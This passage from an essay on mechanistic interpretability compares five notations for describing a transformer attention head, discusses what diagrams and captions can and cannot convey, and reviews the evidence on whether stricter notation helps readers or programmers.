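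An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt, so we can quickly trace a route from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". But the graph is only one case of how the model answers questions about athletes, and it doesn't mark which parts would change with another name.

Stenning and Oberlander treat specificity as a property of a system of representation, not of single drawings, so redrawing a figure more neatly won't remove it. Removing it would require different rules for reading the figure, which several researchers have proposed.

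### One attention head in five notations

The attention head in the earlier translation example compares four target tokens with seven source tokens. In this example, each token's vector has 512 entries, and each query, key and value has 64. The 2017 figure and equation leave unclear which way the softmax runs across the table of scores.

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, describe such a head in six lines of pseudocode. If X holds the target vectors and Z the source vectors, with one column per token, the lines amount to this, without the bias terms:

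Q = W_q X (64 × 4)

K = W_k Z (64 × 7)

V = W_v Z (64 × 7)

S = Kᵀ Q (7 × 4)

S[s, t] = −∞ wherever the mask stops target t from using source s

output = V · softmax(S / √64) (64 × 4)

The paper's pseudocode defines the softmax so that each column sums to one, which makes clear that each target token's seven weights sum to one. The pseudocode for a whole GPT-style model, including training and text generation, takes fewer than 50 lines, compared with about 2,000 lines for one implementation in the programming language C. But readers have to match names across lines to find out where a value came from. Pseudocode also imposes an order that the computation doesn't require, because Q has to come before K on the page although neither depends on the other.

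Chiang, Rush and Barak (2021), in *Named Tensor Notation*, give every axis a name, so that nobody has to remember what the rows and columns are. With axes called target, source, key and value, their equation for the head becomes

weights = softmax_source( Σ_key Q K / √|key| )

output = Σ_source weights · V

Here Σ_key means multiplying matching entries and adding the products along the key axis. The subscript on the softmax means that it normalizes over the source tokens. If we give Q, K and V an extra axis for heads, the same two lines describe all the heads in a layer in parallel.

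Named axes also help with normalization. Chiang and colleagues found that the documentation for PyTorch, a popular software library, used one equation for several kinds of normalization that differ in which axes they average over. A box marked "Norm" doesn't show which axes those are either. The drawback of named axes is that in a language model the source and target tokens are the same sequence, so the author has to rename one copy of its axis. *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026) criticizes this renaming in software, and adds that named axes don't by themselves document a table's shape.

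Tensor network drawings come from physics. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws each array of numbers as a shape with one leg per axis, so a vector has one leg and a matrix two. Joining two legs means multiplying matching entries and summing. If we treat the attention weights as given, the head is three shapes in a row:

target — A — source — Z — entry — W_OV — output entry

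The legs between the shapes represent the sums. The two loose legs represent the axes of the result, one for target tokens and one for entries, so the result is a 4 × 512 table.

These drawings can prevent mistakes. For the trace of AB, the legs form a closed loop, and BA gives the same loop, so the traces are equal. For the Frobenius norm of AB, A's right leg joins B, and the outer legs join a second copy of the product. For BA, A's left leg joins B instead, so the drawing is different. The bug in Elhage and colleagues' composition diagram came from treating these two norms as equal, and a drawing like this might have exposed it.

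The notation's weakness is the softmax, because joining legs can only multiply and add. An author has to invent a symbol for the softmax or treat the attention weights A as given. A drawing that treats A as given looks complete, but it doesn't show that the weights depend on the text. Chiang and colleagues consider graphical notations of this kind best suited to linear functions. Researchers still find them useful for that purpose, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) applies them to models that are interpretable by design.

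In a string diagram, wires carry data and boxes are functions of any kind, including the softmax. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) uses an explicit symbol for copying, so readers don't have to know that a fork means a copy. For our head, the source wire would fork to the key and value boxes. A dashed frame means that its contents repeat in parallel. A frame labelled "4" around the softmax, with a wire of seven numbers leading into it, shows that the softmax runs once for each target token.

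According to Abbott, existing tensor drawings keep track of axes but can't show copying, while the alternative graphical method allows copying but doesn't automatically keep track of sizes. Abbott designed neural circuit diagrams to do both, and *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) classifies them as a specialized form of a more powerful family of string diagrams. Each section of such a diagram corresponds to a module of code. Readers have to learn the notation, but Abbott points out that they need to do so only once, whereas every paper now has its own scheme. Abbott doesn't expect two teams to draw the same network identically, so authors still choose what to show.

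### What the notations can't settle

Multiplying a head's W_OV by −1 makes the head subtract what it used to add, but none of the five descriptions changes, because the head's shapes and operations stay the same. The name-copying heads and negative heads of the "Mary" circuit differ in much this way, and all five notations would describe them identically.

The notations describe what a head computes for any weights, whereas a label such as "name-copying head" is a claim about what one set of trained weights does on certain texts. An author could write the actual weights into a tensor drawing. Taylor does something similar for a toy induction head, but Taylor chose those weights and knew what they were for. In a trained network, someone would still have to work out or test what the weights do.

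The wires and joined legs show only data flow, so they aren't causal claims either. We could print a measured effect beside each wire, but readers would need to know which experiment it came from.

### What a caption would have to include

A caption can supply that information. Imagine a figure with three boxes, labelled A, B and C, and three arrows: from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the logits. A letter beside each of the first two arrows marks the input it enters. The results in this caption are invented:

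> This figure shows three attention heads that help a small language model choose between two ...

A reader could recover very little of this from the picture. They could see that there are three heads, which of them the authors connected, and probably which comes first. The drawing doesn't show whether the threshold was 5% or 50%, or whether the arrows came from an experiment or a calculation on the weights. Someone who knows transformers would notice that the MLP layers are missing, but couldn't tell whether the model can do the task without them. The same boxes and arrows could illustrate a paper on composition scores.

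Captions can correct a diagram only up to a point. Stenning and Oberlander (1994), in *Spatial Inclusion and Analogy for Set Membership*, imagine a picture of a chessboard with one pawn and a convention that the pawn's position shows only which half of the board it is on, not its exact square. This works until we add a second piece. The picture then also shows which piece is nearer the edge, and we need another convention to ignore that. Once we have added enough conventions, the list contains everything we know about the position, and we might as well use it instead of the picture.

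A caption therefore works well if one rule covers every arrow. No single rule covers the published "Mary" graph, because path patching supports some of its arrows better than others. A table with a row for each connection and a column for the evidence would be clearer there, and the figure could sit beside it as an overview.

### The case for leaving things out

Khatri and colleagues point out that a description of a transformer in a graphics processor's low-level instructions would be perfectly accurate but teach nobody anything. They see a current choice between flowcharts that are too informal and descriptions that are too detailed. They also defend ordinary flowcharts, many of which already have an exact mathematical meaning, although the people who draw them don't spell it out.

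Drawing the residual stream as one line with branches makes it obvious that a late layer can receive what an early layer added. Readers would have to derive this from 50 lines of pseudocode. Omitting details helps, because the main point would be harder to find if the drawing also contained every axis, mask and normalization divisor.

Stenning and Oberlander argue that pictures help because they force us to include certain details, which rules out other possibilities. People sometimes cite psychology for a different view, as when Marshall and colleagues summarize Stenning and Oberlander as saying that the power of visual representations lies in omitting information. Ease of search is reason enough to leave things out, since a diagram that contains less is easier to search.

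An omission does harm when the reader's question depends on the missing part and nothing shows that it is missing. Leaving out normalization is fine in a figure that shows the order of the layers, but not in one that readers will use to estimate a head's direct effect. One solution is to provide several levels of detail. Khatri and colleagues let authors move between a version close to code and a simpler one for engineers, using formal rules that connect the two. A paper can get much of the benefit with less work by printing a simple figure and putting the pseudocode in an appendix.

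### Does stricter notation help readers or programmers?

There is some evidence that specifying models precisely helps programmers. Phuong and Hutter report that turning source code into pseudocode exposed implementation errors in an earlier project. Abbott cites a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, in which drawing models explicitly as tensor networks made it possible to rewrite them with better-performing parallel algorithms. A specification separate from the code also gives people something to check the code against. Chiang and colleagues note that one PyTorch function behaved differently in versions 1.10, 1.11 and 1.12, so if a paper defined its model only by its code, that definition could change with the PyTorch version.

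Stricter notation can also help researchers find new questions. Khatri and colleagues used their diagrams to list the ways of combining up to five common parts of attention, and had 14 distinct mechanisms after removing redundant ones. They compared these on one representative task and found that a mechanism's structure didn't seem to affect performance.

There is much less evidence about whether new notation helps readers. Chiang and colleagues support theirs with worked examples, and Abbott adds working code, but neither compares how well people understand the old and new notation. The Net2Vis study did test readers, but found no significant gain over the original figures from published papers.

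More formal papers aren't necessarily clearer. In the study by Raff that Abbott cites, papers with more equations were less likely to be reproducible without the authors' code. Abbott takes this as a sign that current notation communicates badly. It could also mean that papers with many equations describe more difficult methods.

Larkin and Simon's work suggests that results will be mixed, because diagrams help only people who have learned the procedures for using them. This may be why physics students who lack those procedures refuse to draw diagrams. They compare this to Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language but traditionally use different alphabets, so people fluent in one script struggle with newspapers in the other. Similarly, a researcher who has never seen a neural circuit diagram may find an ordinary drawing with a careful caption easier to understand correctly,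 even though it contains less information.
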